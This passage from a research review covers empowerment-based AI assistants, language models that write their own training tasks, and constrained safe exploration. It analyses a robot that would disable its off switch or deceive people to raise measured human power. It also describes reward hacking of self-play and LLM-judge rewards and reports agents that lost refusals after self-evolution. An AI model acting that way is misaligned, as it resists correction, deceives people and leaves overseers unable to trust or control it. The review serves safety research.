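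The bonus made the copilot steady the lander, which some players said reduced their sideways control. On a seven-point scale, players rated their control at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions they had asked. When the researchers set the weight c too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. The reward encourages hovering because a lander in the air can still go to many places, unlike one on the ground.

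Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the variance with the person's effective empowerment, based on the actions she actually takes. The assistant's reward is an estimate of

log [P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s)]

where s is the current state, a is the person's action and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later. Suppose a person uses two doors equally often and each leads to its own room. Knowing which door she chose doubles the probability of the room she ends up in, from one half to 1, so the reward is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If both doors led to the same room, her choice would make no difference and the reward would be 0.

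They also prove a link to what people want. Let J be the total reward that the person can expect, averaged over many possible reward functions, and let β measure how reliably she chooses good actions. Then

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × J

so the person's empowerment sets a floor under her average reward. The floor rises slowly, because quadrupling empowerment only doubles it. The proof also assumes that the agent looks far ahead, that the person can eventually reach every state, and that her possible rewards are spread evenly over all of them. Real goals aren't spread evenly, and a floor under the average guarantees nothing to a person with one particular goal.

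They tested the method without real people, pairing the assistant with a program trained to imitate human players in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game. In a cramped kitchen the pair scored 91 points, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random, 39 when it inferred the simulated player's reward and 5 with Du and colleagues' method. In a ring-shaped kitchen every method scored low, with 8.4 for the new one and 6.0 for random actions. There the assistant learned to wait until the simulated player had put an onion in an empty pot and then add another, although a second pot was nearly full. This followed the player's lead but lost some efficiency.

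### Stopping where a choice begins

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. These assistants often start well but then write a long block based on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to fix. To avoid this, Ellis and colleagues trained the assistant to stop at decision points.

They take a finished program, cut it at a random place and ask a language model how probable each next piece of text was. The assistant then learns to suggest the longest continuation of length i for which

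−log₂ P(next i pieces | text so far) < η

where η is a threshold. With η = 0.32, the whole continuation must have a probability above 0.80. Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3. The first three together have a probability of 0.81 and all four have 0.24, so the assistant learns to write three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

The rule is linked to empowerment because an action can't carry more information about the future than the uncertainty in the action itself. If anyone could predict the next line, the programmer gains no influence by typing it, and the assistant may as well do so. However, a choice that is hard to predict may still have little influence. A programmer may be equally likely to call a variable "i" or "j", but the choice hardly affects the program. The rule therefore finds places where the programmer might do different things,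 including some where the difference won't matter.

In the main tests, another language model stood in for the programmer and also wrote the solutions used to train the assistants. On 554 competitive programming problems, this simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192 per cent higher with assistants trained by the method than with assistants trained on continuations chosen without the rule.

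Eighteen people then tried an assistant trained with a looser threshold of 4 and an untrained one limited to 20 pieces of text at a time. Seventy-eight per cent said they would rather use the trained assistant. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, against 6.2 per cent for the other, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant made shorter suggestions and fewer of them, about 208 per person against 333, which may explain part of the preference. In the simulated tests, though, it beat assistants that only kept their suggestions short. The user study measured preferences and typing, so it doesn't establish that people solved more problems.

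### Counting the goals a person could reach

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham made the most elaborate proposal in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They measure a person's power as

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

where the sum runs over every goal g that she might have, and V(g) is the probability that she would reach g if she wanted it. The robot never tries to find out which goal is hers. Squaring the probabilities favours reliability. Two outcomes that she can choose for certain give 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, each deciding between two different outcomes, gives log₂ (4 × ¼), or 0 bits.

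Suppose a robot can do task A or task B for a person. If it does A without asking, she is certain to get A and can't get B, so her power is 0 bits. If it offers her two unlabelled buttons, she has to guess, so she has a one-half chance of getting whichever task she wants, and her power is log₂(½) = −1 bit. If it labels the buttons and she reliably presses the right one, her power is 1 bit. The robot therefore does best by explaining in advance how it will respond to her, and worst by leaving her to guess.

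Other results also depend on how reliably people choose. Standard empowerment rises with every extra option, but Heitzig and Potham's measure eventually falls, because people make more mistakes when choosing from a long menu. If a person makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time and is fairly patient, the robot will ask her to confirm an order twice before it acts. Heitzig and Potham also make the robot choose partly at random, so that it doesn't fully maximise a flawed measure.

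They derived most of these behaviours on paper. Their one experiment used a small grid in which a locked door separated a person from part of the floor. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside. Its reward did not depend on where the person then went.

### Would such an agent accept an off switch?

An agent rewarded for a person's empowerment has a reason to keep its off switch working, because the switch gives her another outcome to choose. But the agent can't help her once it is off, so it also has a reason to disable the switch.

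Suppose that in each round a robot's help gives a person eight outcomes to choose from, or 3 bits, and that she has only two, or 1 bit, without it. The discount factor is 0.9 per round. With no switch, her total is 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. A button that destroys the robot adds a ninth outcome and raises each round to 3.17 bits. If the robot expects her to press it with probability p in each round, the total is

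V = 3.17 + 0.9 × [(1 − p) × V + p × 10]

where 10 is her total without the robot. If p is 10 per cent, V is about 21.4, so the robot does better to disable the button. It leaves the button alone only if p is below about 0.9 per cent. For a button that pauses the robot for one round, the limit rises to about 9 per cent.

Heitzig and Potham's own analysis shows the same pattern. Their robot would generally keep a pause button, but it would disable a destroy button unless it thought the person was very unlikely to use it. A robot that considered itself very helpful might disable the pause button too.

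Heitzig and Potham reply that it isn't clear whether this is undesirable, since the robot refuses to be switched off only when refusing increases human power overall. That reply relies on the robot's estimate of its own usefulness. People mostly want an off switch in case the robot is wrong about something, and that could include how useful it is.

The robot may also gain power without seeking it. If it does research and reports its findings, it may be able to use results that people can't understand, and its power would then grow faster than theirs.

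### When helping one person harms another

Most of these tests involved one person and one assistant. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander, who shares the space but whom the assistant has no instruction to help. They define bystander disempowerment as

D = J(reference) − J(trained)

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment summed over an episode, first with a reference assistant that acts at random and then with the trained one. If D is positive, the trained assistant has cost the bystander influence.

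They also prove a condition under which this happens. Suppose the trained assistant makes ten more moves than the reference that help the user but reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits each. If everything else it does differently restores less than 2 bits in total, the bystander loses empowerment overall. The proof is little more than arithmetic, but it traces the loss to the assistant's choices, since a layout can allow harmful moves without forcing the assistant to make them.

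The experiment used 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each planned a route to a goal, and when either arrived, a new goal appeared elsewhere. Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of capability. In every layout they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment three steps ahead and another to help the user reach an inferred goal. Neither reward included a term for the bystander. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

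| What the assistant could do | Empowerment maximisation | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two objectives could be due to chance in the first two rows, but it is far too large for that in the last two. A more capable assistant did less harm when its reward favoured open space in general, and more when it served a single inferred goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that with the first kind of reward, an assistant free to move any box can find ways to help the user without obstructing anyone. An assistant serving a single inferred goal has little reason to look for them.

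They suggest that the widest gap arises because the goal-inference assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's progress, and freezes the bystander to remove it. The other assistant's reward comes from simulations in which the bystander moves at random, so it already allows for those movements and gains less by stopping them.

They didn't test this explanation, and it depends on how they estimated empowerment. Unpredictable interference lowers empowerment in principle, so an assistant might start freezing the bystander if it could calculate how much that would help the user. The 27 per cent figure may also make the trained assistant look better than it is, if the random assistant used for comparison sometimes froze the bystander too.

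Yang and colleagues studied the worst-affected layouts and found that the assistants caused harm in several ways. Under empowerment maximisation, but not under goal inference, an assistant that could only push boxes moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. Another arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it. In a third layout, the assistant caused harm by inaction. The bystander began trapped by a box in a corner where the user's goal never appeared, and the assistant left the box in place.

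The obvious fix is to add the bystander's empowerment to the reward. Yang and colleagues tried this on a separate set of 110 layouts, in which a person had to collect a key before entering the goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. Rewarding the assistant for both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced how often the user reached a goal.

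### Whose empowerment, and over what horizon?

A joint objective needs weights, and Yang and colleagues point out that the mathematics does not determine them. With the equal weights they use, one person's gain can also offset another's loss. If the user has 3 bits of empowerment and the bystander has 1, an assistant that raises the user to 5 and lowers the bystander to 0 increases the sum from 4 to 5.

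Heitzig and Potham's way of adding people up would rule this out. At each moment their robot tries to keep the following sum small:

Σ 2^(−W)

where W is each person's power in bits. The same change raises the sum from 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.625 to about 0.031 + 1 = 1.031, so the robot wouldn't make it. They chose the formula so that no gain to one other person, however large, could compensate for taking away someone's last choice between two options.

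The protection weakens as the number of people grows. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, which gives a sum of 1.5. If the robot takes away the first person's last choice and raises the other two to 10 bits, the sum falls to about 1.002, so the change scores better under the formula. A guarantee would need a separate rule that no total could override.

The method also doesn't determine whose empowerment counts. Myers and colleagues note that designers could easily reward the agent for empowering only one person, or reverse the sign of the reward to handicap a political opponent. Ellis and colleagues add that someone could train an assistant to empower itself, which would make it seek power in general. They say their own method doesn't pose this risk because it serves collaboration with people. That is true of the method as they used it, but others could still change it.

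How far ahead empowerment is measured matters as much as whose empowerment it is. Yang and colleagues looked three steps ahead, and Ellis and colleagues' link to empowerment concerns only the next piece of text. A reward with so short a horizon can't reflect a slow loss, such as a programmer forgetting how to write code that her assistant now completes for her.

A long horizon makes the agent protective. Heitzig and Potham's robot weighs the power a person would gain from a dangerous tool against the power she would lose if she hurt herself, so it hands over the tool only if it expects her to use good judgement. To discourage dependence, they suggest making the robot assume a small constant chance that it will break down or turn against people, which would give it a reason to keep them able to manage without it.

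### Unwanted options and the model of the person

Another difficulty is that people often want to use up their options, and a reward for keeping options open then works against them. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who want a child. A family with a child has fewer choices of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children for that reason. The hovering lander is a small example of the same problem.

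One reply is to measure effective empowerment. Myers and colleagues argue that this helps a person reach the states she wants rather than every possible state. It works less well for someone who has made up her mind. If she always tries the left-hand door, her choice is predictable, so the assistant gets no reward at that point for unlocking it. It would get more reward by steering her to places where she hesitates. Du and colleagues kept a task in the reward and gave empowerment a small weight (0.001 in the lander study), but designers then have to specify a task again.

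These methods avoid guessing what a person wants, but most of them still need a model of how she chooses. Yang and colleagues assume in their estimates that she moves at random, and Ellis and colleagues use a language model to predict what she will type. Myers and colleagues avoid an explicit model by having the assistant learn from her recorded actions, but the assistant must be able to observe those actions and must learn by trial and error alongside her.

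Heitzig and Potham's model has the most parts, including how often a person acts from habit, how reliably she otherwise picks the better action, and what she expects other people to do. The robot would offer too many options or dangerous ones if it overestimated her judgement, and would withhold options if it underestimated her judgement. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could also produce a convenient but inaccurate model, leading the robot to conclude that it has given people power they don't have.

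Even with an accurate model, the robot has a reason to deceive people. It might increase their total power by giving them false beliefs about each other when they would do better by trusting one another than by acting on what others will really do. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing any gap between what people expect of others and how those others behave, but the robot would calculate that penalty from its own model too.

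## What goes wrong when language models propose their own tasks?

When a language model writes its own training problems, people no longer choose which problems are worth solving or supply the correct answers. Several models trained this way have become better at mathematics and programming. But the rewards for writing problems can favour ones that teach the model nothing, and some models have become more willing to carry out harmful requests after training on their own tasks. It isn't clear that the choice of tasks caused this change.

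### A proposer, a solver and a judge

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model in two roles. As the proposer, it writes programming puzzles, and as the solver, it answers them. Every puzzle involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces. Suppose the program doubles each number in a list and adds up the results, so that the input [1, 2, 3] gives the output 12. The model practises three types of task:

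- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output, 12.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input. The list [6] would also count as correct, because it gives 12 too.
- In induction, it sees some pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes the program. Its program must also work on pairs it hasn't seen.

The judge is a code executor, software that runs other programs. It checks that each proposed program works, rejects any that use packages that could damage the system, and runs each program twice to make sure the output is the same. It then supplies the correct answer and marks the solver's attempts. People designed the types of task, the checks and the rewards, but wrote only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

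The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on r, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 0 if r is 0 or 1, and 1 − r otherwise

If the solver makes eight attempts at each puzzle, the proposer earns 0.125 for a puzzle solved seven times, 0.875 for one solved once, and nothing for one solved every time or never. The reward therefore rises with difficulty, but so does the risk that every attempt fails and the proposer earns nothing. The proposer's average reward is highest, at about 0.65, when the solver has about a 26 per cent chance of success on each attempt.

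On standard tests, the method raised the average programming and mathematics score of a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) from 40.2 to 50.4. This was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had learned from problems people had collected. Training the proposer added little. In a separate comparison, a model trained only as a solver, on puzzles from an untrained proposer, scored 45.4, against 46.8 with the full method.

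### When the majority answer counts as true

A code executor can only mark problems that take the form of programs. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without one so that they could train on mathematics questions in ordinary language. They started with two copies of the same model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them, and trained the two in turn. The solver answers each question ten times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the challenger's reward is

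reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

The challenger's reward is 0 when all ten answers are identical, 0.6 when they split seven to three, and 1, the maximum, when they split evenly. If all ten answers differ, p is 0.1 and the reward is 0.2.

R-Zero also improved a model with 4 billion parameters, raising its score on mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.1 after three rounds. A copy trained on a dataset with human labels reached about the same score. Unlike *Absolute Zero*, R-Zero has no source of correct answers outside the solver, so if most of the solver's answers contain the same mistake, the solver trains on that mistake as the correct answer.

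### A coin toss as an exam question

Suppose the challenger writes, "I tossed a fair coin. Heads is 1 and tails is 0. What is the number?" A solver that guesses will give each answer half the time, so p is ½ and the reward is 1, the maximum, although the solver can learn nothing from the question. This is a new form of the noisy-TV problem, in which the reward comes from the solver's disagreement with itself instead of from prediction error.

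Ten guesses rarely split exactly in half, so the coin question would earn about 0.75 on average. A genuine question that the solver gets right half the time would also earn about 0.75, because the number of correct answers varies by chance in the same way. The reward therefore does not favor the genuine question.

Unlike the television, the coin question would eventually stop earning the challenger a reward. If six of the ten answers were "heads", the system would record "heads" as correct and train the solver to say it. Once the solver said it every time, p would be 1 and the reward 0. The solver would then consistently give an answer it had no way to work out, and the challenger could move on to questions about dice or raffles. A solver that always replied that the question had no answer would earn the challenger no reward, so the size of the problem depends on how readily the solver guesses.

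The code executor in *Absolute Zero* gives better protection against tasks with random answers, because it checks that a program returns the same result twice. A program that tossed a coin would fail this check half the time, and the proposer would lose 1 point. If the program passed, the solver would guess correctly about half the time, and the proposer would get about 0.5 points. On average, the proposer would lose about 0.25 points for each coin-toss program.

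However, the executor doesn't exclude deterministic programs that are too intricate for the solver to follow. Suppose a program puts its input through hundreds of scrambling steps and returns 0, 1, 2 or 3. It always returns the same result for the same input, so it passes. A solver that can't follow the steps will guess correctly a quarter of the time. With eight attempts, the proposer's average reward will be 0.65, almost the highest average possible. This may be rare in practice. Zhao and colleagues' proposer wrote recognisable problems, such as editing strings of text or finding the area of a triangle.

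### Falling accuracy

Huang and colleagues train the solver only on questions for which between three and seven of the ten answers agree, partly because widely scattered answers often mean that the question is ambiguous. Removing this filter lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average on tests of general reasoning from 31.2 to 26.7. But the filter works poorly against questions with two equally likely answers, such as the coin question, which would pass about 89 per cent of the time. The challenger also loses reward for writing many similar questions in one batch, but the system measures similarity by shared wording, so a coin question and a raffle question might not count as similar.

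Huang and colleagues estimated how often the majority answer was right by comparing it with the answer from GPT-4o, a stronger model, on 200 questions from each of the first three rounds. The two matched on 79 per cent of questions in the first round, 69 per cent in the second and 63 per cent in the third. The questions also became harder. The solver from the first round got 59 per cent of that round's questions right, but only 47 per cent of the third round's.

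By this standard, more than a third of the answers in the third round were wrong. The comparison counts all of GPT-4o's answers as correct, but GPT-4o probably made more mistakes on the harder questions too, so the true decline could be smaller or larger. The figures also don't show how many of the challenger's questions had no proper answer and how many were hard questions that the solver got wrong.

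Performance eventually fell as well. The 4-billion-parameter model dropped from 49.1 to 46.5 in the fourth round, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first. Both stayed well above their starting scores. Huang and colleagues call the falling accuracy a potential bottleneck but don't show that it caused the drop in performance. In an interview with VentureBeat, Huang acknowledged that the falling accuracy was a fundamental problem for models that train themselves.

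Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, describe a similar pattern in another method that trains models on their own answers. A 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 over three rounds, but further rounds brought little improvement or lowered the score. They attribute this to errors accumulating in the answers, and warn that majority voting can reinforce answers that are consistent but wrong.

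Researchers have begun to replace rewards based on the solver's uncertainty. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) trains a model to use tools to answer questions about images. It argues that uncertainty is an unreliable guide here, because a question can confuse the solver without requiring a tool or making the solver better at using one. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) proposes rewarding the question writer when several solvers disagree.

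That resembles the ensembles other researchers use against the noisy-TV problem, but it doesn't automatically give the same protection. Forward models can all predict the average of a random screen, but solvers have to give a specific answer. If the reward compared one answer from each of two solvers, they would disagree about a coin toss half the time, and the proposer would still be rewarded for asking about it.

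### Tasks that no program can mark

Mathematics and programming tasks are easy to grade because their answers are right or wrong. Systems that train on tasks without such answers, such as writing an essay or a research plan, often use another language model as the judge. The solver can then learn to get higher scores from the judge without getting better at the task.

To test how well such judges resist superficial features, Yu and colleagues gave nine models 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead a judge. Without written criteria, the models' average accuracy in choosing the better answer ranged from 36 to 54 per cent. With criteria, it rose to between 64 and 84 per cent. Because the examples were chosen to mislead, these figures overstate how often a judge would err on ordinary work. But training gives a solver an incentive to find such cases, since it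 earns reward whenever the judge is mistaken.

### The "uh-oh moment"

Zhao and colleagues also applied their method to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and noticed some worrying passages in its reasoning. In the one they quote, the model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this the "uh-oh moment" and concluded that a system that writes its own tasks still needs oversight.

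The passage is weak evidence that self-proposed tasks change a model's aims. Zhao and colleagues say that such passages appeared occasionally, but they don't give a rate or compare it with the rate before training. The model didn't act on the statement, and could only write and solve puzzles. The proposer also earns reward for puzzles that the solver usually fails, so "outsmarting machines" may have meant only writing a difficult puzzle. Yu and colleagues cite the same passage and suggest that further rounds of training could strengthen such reasoning, but they don't measure whether this happens.

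### Measuring the loss of safety

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use "misevolution" to mean unintended and harmful changes in an agent that improves itself. To study self-proposed tasks, they took models that other researchers had trained on such tasks and compared test results from before and after that training.

Shao and colleagues found that all five models became less safe. Four came from *Absolute Zero* and had 7 or 14 billion parameters. The researchers tested these models on collections of harmful requests, including the widely used HarmBench, and recorded the share of safe responses. They also asked the two coding models to write malicious code. They tested the fifth model, a 70-billion-parameter model from AgentGen, on safety problems that arise when a model acts as an agent. It had been trained on planning tasks in environments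 that a language model had generated.

They also repeated the *Absolute Zero* training on two of the 7-billion-parameter models and ran HarmBench every 10 steps for 200 steps. Safety declined gradually during training, so the result doesn't depend on one unlucky final version.

The clearest change in behaviour was in SEAgent, which operates a computer and generates harder tasks for itself based on its recent failures. After training on these tasks, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing sites, which are fake pages designed to steal information. It also showed unsafe intentions more often in most risk categories on a test of computer-use hazards.

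Shao and colleagues found that safety fell even when the tasks the models had generated contained nothing explicitly unsafe. They then gave one of the 7-billion-parameter models brief safety training, which raised its share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent. That was still lower than before the model began training on its own tasks.

The results for the *Absolute Zero* models need some caution. Two of the four started from "base" models, which are trained to predict text but have little or no training to refuse requests, so they had less safety training to lose than a finished assistant would. Part of the decline may also reflect greater ability, since a model that gets better at reasoning and following instructions can answer a harmful question more fully. This explanation fits SEAgent less well, because it stopped refusing things it had refused before.

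### Self-chosen tasks or more training?

These before-and-after comparisons show that safety fell during training on self-proposed tasks, but not that the choice of tasks caused the decline. Any further training might make a model refuse harmful requests less often. Shao and colleagues cite research on safety problems in ordinary fine-tuning, where people select the data.

Other experiments in the same study suggest that a decline can occur even when the agent doesn't choose its own tasks. In one, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a standard set of software problems. Its parameters stayed fixed, but it kept notes on strategies that had worked and consulted them later. Its refusal rate for malicious coding requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent. When the researchers told it to treat the notes as references and decide for itself, the rate rose to 66.9 per cent.

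In another experiment, software searched for the best way to organise the steps in a coding agent's work, again using a standard set of problems. The best method it found was to generate three solutions and combine them. Refusals fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, partly because the combining step tended to favour the most detailed solution, which could also be the most harmful. In both experiments, the agent became less safe as it improved at tasks it had not set itself.

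A simulated customer-service agent also learned from its own records. It acted safely for about 60 rounds, and then its behaviour changed suddenly. Shortly before the change, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. This agent hadn't chosen its own tasks either, but it had drawn its own conclusion about what counted as success.

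To isolate the effect of self-chosen tasks, researchers could train three copies of one model for the same number of steps. The first would solve problems written by people, the second would solve problems from an untrained proposer, and the third would solve problems from a proposer that also learns. Suppose the share of safe responses fell by 10 percentage points in the first copy, 12 in the second and 17 in the third. Further training would then account for 10 points of the third copy's drop, letting a model write the problems would account for 2, and rewarding the proposer for difficulty would account for 5. Zhao and colleagues have already compared performance with an untrained and a trained proposer, so adding safety tests would be fairly simple.

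Even if self-chosen tasks do not add to the decline, they could make it harder to correct. Shao and colleagues point out that people who select the training data can add examples of safe behaviour, but they have less control over what a model practises when it generates its own data. This is a reasonable concern, although designers could still mix their own examples into the training, or test the model at intervals and stop training if they find a decline.

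### Agents left without a task

A language model can choose its own task without having been trained on tasks it proposed. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents no task and recorded what they did. Each agent could write to a memory and message a human operator, who normally replied only when contacted. Its instructions included "You have no external task and can do what you want." After each response, the system restarted the agent with its previous notes, for ten cycles in all.

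Szeider ran six models from four companies three times each and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

| Pattern | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a project | 7 | Designing an algorithm based on ant colonies |
| Experimenting on itself | 4 | Predicting its own next action |
| Philosophising about its own nature | 7 | Discussing whether its identity persists between cycles |

The pattern depended strongly on the model. All six runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 turned into projects, and all three runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy, while xAI's Grok 4 produced each pattern once. In one of the projects, o3 invented a "negative pheromone" to steer simulated ants away from hazards, wrote code to test the idea and looked for errors in it, although it could not run the code. In one of the experiments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin the next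 cycle by messaging the operator, but read its own notes instead.

No agent asked for more capabilities, complained about its limits or tried to continue past the end of the session. This is mildly reassuring, but the agents had little opportunity to do anything dangerous because they could only use their memory and send messages. Eighteen runs are also too few to rule out uncommon behaviour, since behaviour that appears in 10 per cent of runs would be missing from all 18 about 15 per cent of the time.

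The instructions may also have encouraged the agent to reflect and invent projects, since they described it as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. The operator's replies influenced some runs too. When Claude Opus 4.1 asked about the aim of their interaction, the operator mentioned being mortal, and the agent went on to write about how finitude creates meaning. Szeider attributes the patterns to the models' training and doesn't treat them as evidence of self-awareness.

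Later work also found that models differ in how varied their requests are. Yu and colleagues asked several models to write 1,000 requests each with no starting examples, and estimated how many distinct kinds of request each set contained. DeepSeek-V4 produced the equivalent of about 12 and GPT-5.5 about 11, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2 produced fewer. A reference set of only 175 requests contained the equivalent of 20. When the researchers used that whole set to prompt new requests, the new requests contained the equivalent of 29.

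A model that writes its own training may therefore practise a narrow range of tasks that reflects its earlier training. Szeider's results suggest the range would differ between models, so researchers can't assume that a test of one model predicts what another will choose.

### How far the evidence reaches frontier agents

The evidence on self-proposed tasks comes mostly from small models. The largest in *Absolute Zero* had 14 billion parameters and the largest in *R-Zero* had 8 billion. Both studies found that larger models benefited for longer, so training on self-proposed tasks may become more attractive as models grow. Neither measured whether larger models keep more of their safety training. Szeider's agents used some of the strongest models of 2025, but they had no loop for proposing tasks and training on them, and they had almost no tools.

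The method is spreading. *MM-Zero* (2026) extends it to models that work with images by adding a third role that writes code to draw the pictures. *LongZero* (2026) applies it to reasoning over long texts and cites other work that extends it to games and agents. Badly chosen tasks are riskier for agents than for models that only solve puzzles, where they just waste computation, because an agent with access to accounts or files could change something outside the training system.

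The agents whose unauthorised actions AI laboratories disclosed in 2026 had been assigned tasks, so these actions are evidence about the sub-goals agents choose for themselves, not about the effects of curiosity rewards.

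## Can limits on actions make exploration safe?

Designers can limit what a curious agent may do while it collects its rewards. In small tests, such limits have worked well against hazards the designers had listed, provided the agent started with a safe way to behave. They do much less against unlisted hazards.

### A budget for harm

The designers write a cost function, which gives a number for the harm done at each step, and choose a budget d. The agent's problem is then to

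maximise J_int(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where π is the policy, J_int is the total intrinsic reward it can expect in an episode, and J_c is the total cost it can expect. For a robot arm, the cost might be 1 for every collision. If the designers simply subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward, a large enough bonus could outweigh any collision. With a budget, no amount of curiosity reward pays for going over it.

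*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) describes a system with limits like this, in which a robot discovers its own range of movements in the real world without a list of skills to learn. The expected cost of every skill must stay at or below zero. The paper gives falling, which can damage the robot, as an example of a hazard.

### Putting a price on cost

The usual way to solve such a problem is the Lagrangian method, which gives cost a price λ. The agent maximises

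J_int − λ × (J_c − d)

and after each round the algorithm raises λ if the cost was over budget and lowers it if the cost was under.

A robot is exploring a kitchen where the most informative place also has the highest cost. In each round it can study the workbench, which earns 2 points of intrinsic reward at no cost, or the lit stove, which earns 10 points at a cost of 5. The budget is 1, λ starts at 0, and each round adds a quarter of (cost − budget) to λ. The stove is worth 10 − 5λ and the workbench is worth 2.

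| Round | λ | Stove is worth | Robot studies | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | Stove | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | Stove | +1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | Bench | −0.25 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.25 | Bench | −0.25 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Stove | +1 |
| 6 | 2.5 | −2.5 | Bench | −0.25 |

From round 5 on, the robot returns to the stove every fifth round. Its average cost is exactly 1, as required, but each visit uses five times the budget. It also went over budget in each of the first two rounds, before the penalty had risen high enough.

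Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, criticise earlier guarantees for constrained exploration on these grounds. A guarantee about the average lets cheap rounds cancel expensive ones, and it doesn't give engineers a single policy to deploy, because averaging the weights of several neural networks rarely produces a sensible network. Their agent's objective is to spread its time as evenly as possible over states and actions. They replace the moving price with a fixed penalty, β times the square of any overspend. If the kitchen robot goes to the stove with probability p, it maximises

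2 + 8p − β × (5p − 1)²

whenever 5p is above the budget of 1. With β = 8 the best p is 0.22, which gives an expected cost of 1.1, and a larger β brings it closer to 1. Wolf and colleagues prove that, in worlds with finitely many states, the last policy their method produces is close to the best one and at most slightly over budget. The proof doesn't limit what the agent does before then.

Even a policy that meets the budget exactly would send the robot to the stove in one episode out of five. Expected cost is a good measure for harms that add up, such as wear or energy use, but a poor one for a broken arm, because four safe episodes don't repair the damage done in the fifth.

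Curiosity makes the penalty on actions harder to set. The 10 points of curiosity reward that the robot gets from the stove fall as it learns, so a penalty that was right last week becomes too high. If the robot is rewarded for prediction error and the flame flickers randomly, it would keep using its whole budget on noise.

The agent usually has to estimate costs from experience too. If it underestimates the cost of a dangerous region, it will explore that region too much, as *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) points out. The paper's method records costly regions and adds an extra cost near them, which helps only after the agent has visited them. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, describe the opposite failure, in which heavy penalties for early mistakes leave the agent so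 cautious that it stops looking for better behaviour.

### Exploring where the model is sure

A safer approach is to predict how much harm a behaviour would do before trying it. The agent learns a model that gives a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ for each state and action. The model treats irreducible noise separately, so σ measures only uncertainty that more data would remove. The agent then considers every model whose predictions lie within βσ of μ, where β (unrelated to the penalty above) sets the level of confidence. It may follow a policy only if the expected harm stays within a set limit under the worst of these models.

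Suppose a robot is pushing a jar towards the edge of a table, 12 centimetres away. It predicts that a gentle push will move the jar 6 centimetres, give or take 2, and that a hard push will move it 10, give or take 4. The hard push might move the jar 14 centimetres, so the robot is not allowed to try it. Some gentle pushes teach the robot more about the jar and the table, which reduces its uncertainty about the hard push to 1.5 centimetres. It now predicts that a hard push will move the jar at most 11.5 centimetres, so the hard push is allowed.

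The same σ can serve as the intrinsic reward, so that the robot tries the permitted pushes it knows least about. Separating ignorance from noise matters for the limit as well as for the reward, because if σ included noise, the limit might always block a harmless push on a bumpy part of the table.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) puts this into practice by randomly sampling a set of models and requiring each policy to stay within a slightly reduced budget in all of them. The agent pursues an ordinary task. Instead of an exploration bonus, it has a second constraint that requires each policy to pass through enough uncertainty. This forces the agent to explore only when pursuing the task wouldn't teach it enough. Exploration ends when no safe policy can meet that requirement.

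Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost is within budget in every episode. The proof requires at least one sampled model to be close to the truth, which can take an enormous number of samples. If a sample has a 1 per cent chance of being close enough in one dimension of the state, 299 samples give 95 per cent confidence that at least one is. With four dimensions, the chance falls to 1 in 100 million, and the same confidence requires about 300 million samples. They report that far fewer work in practice, but the evidence for safety then comes from the experiment rather than the theorem.

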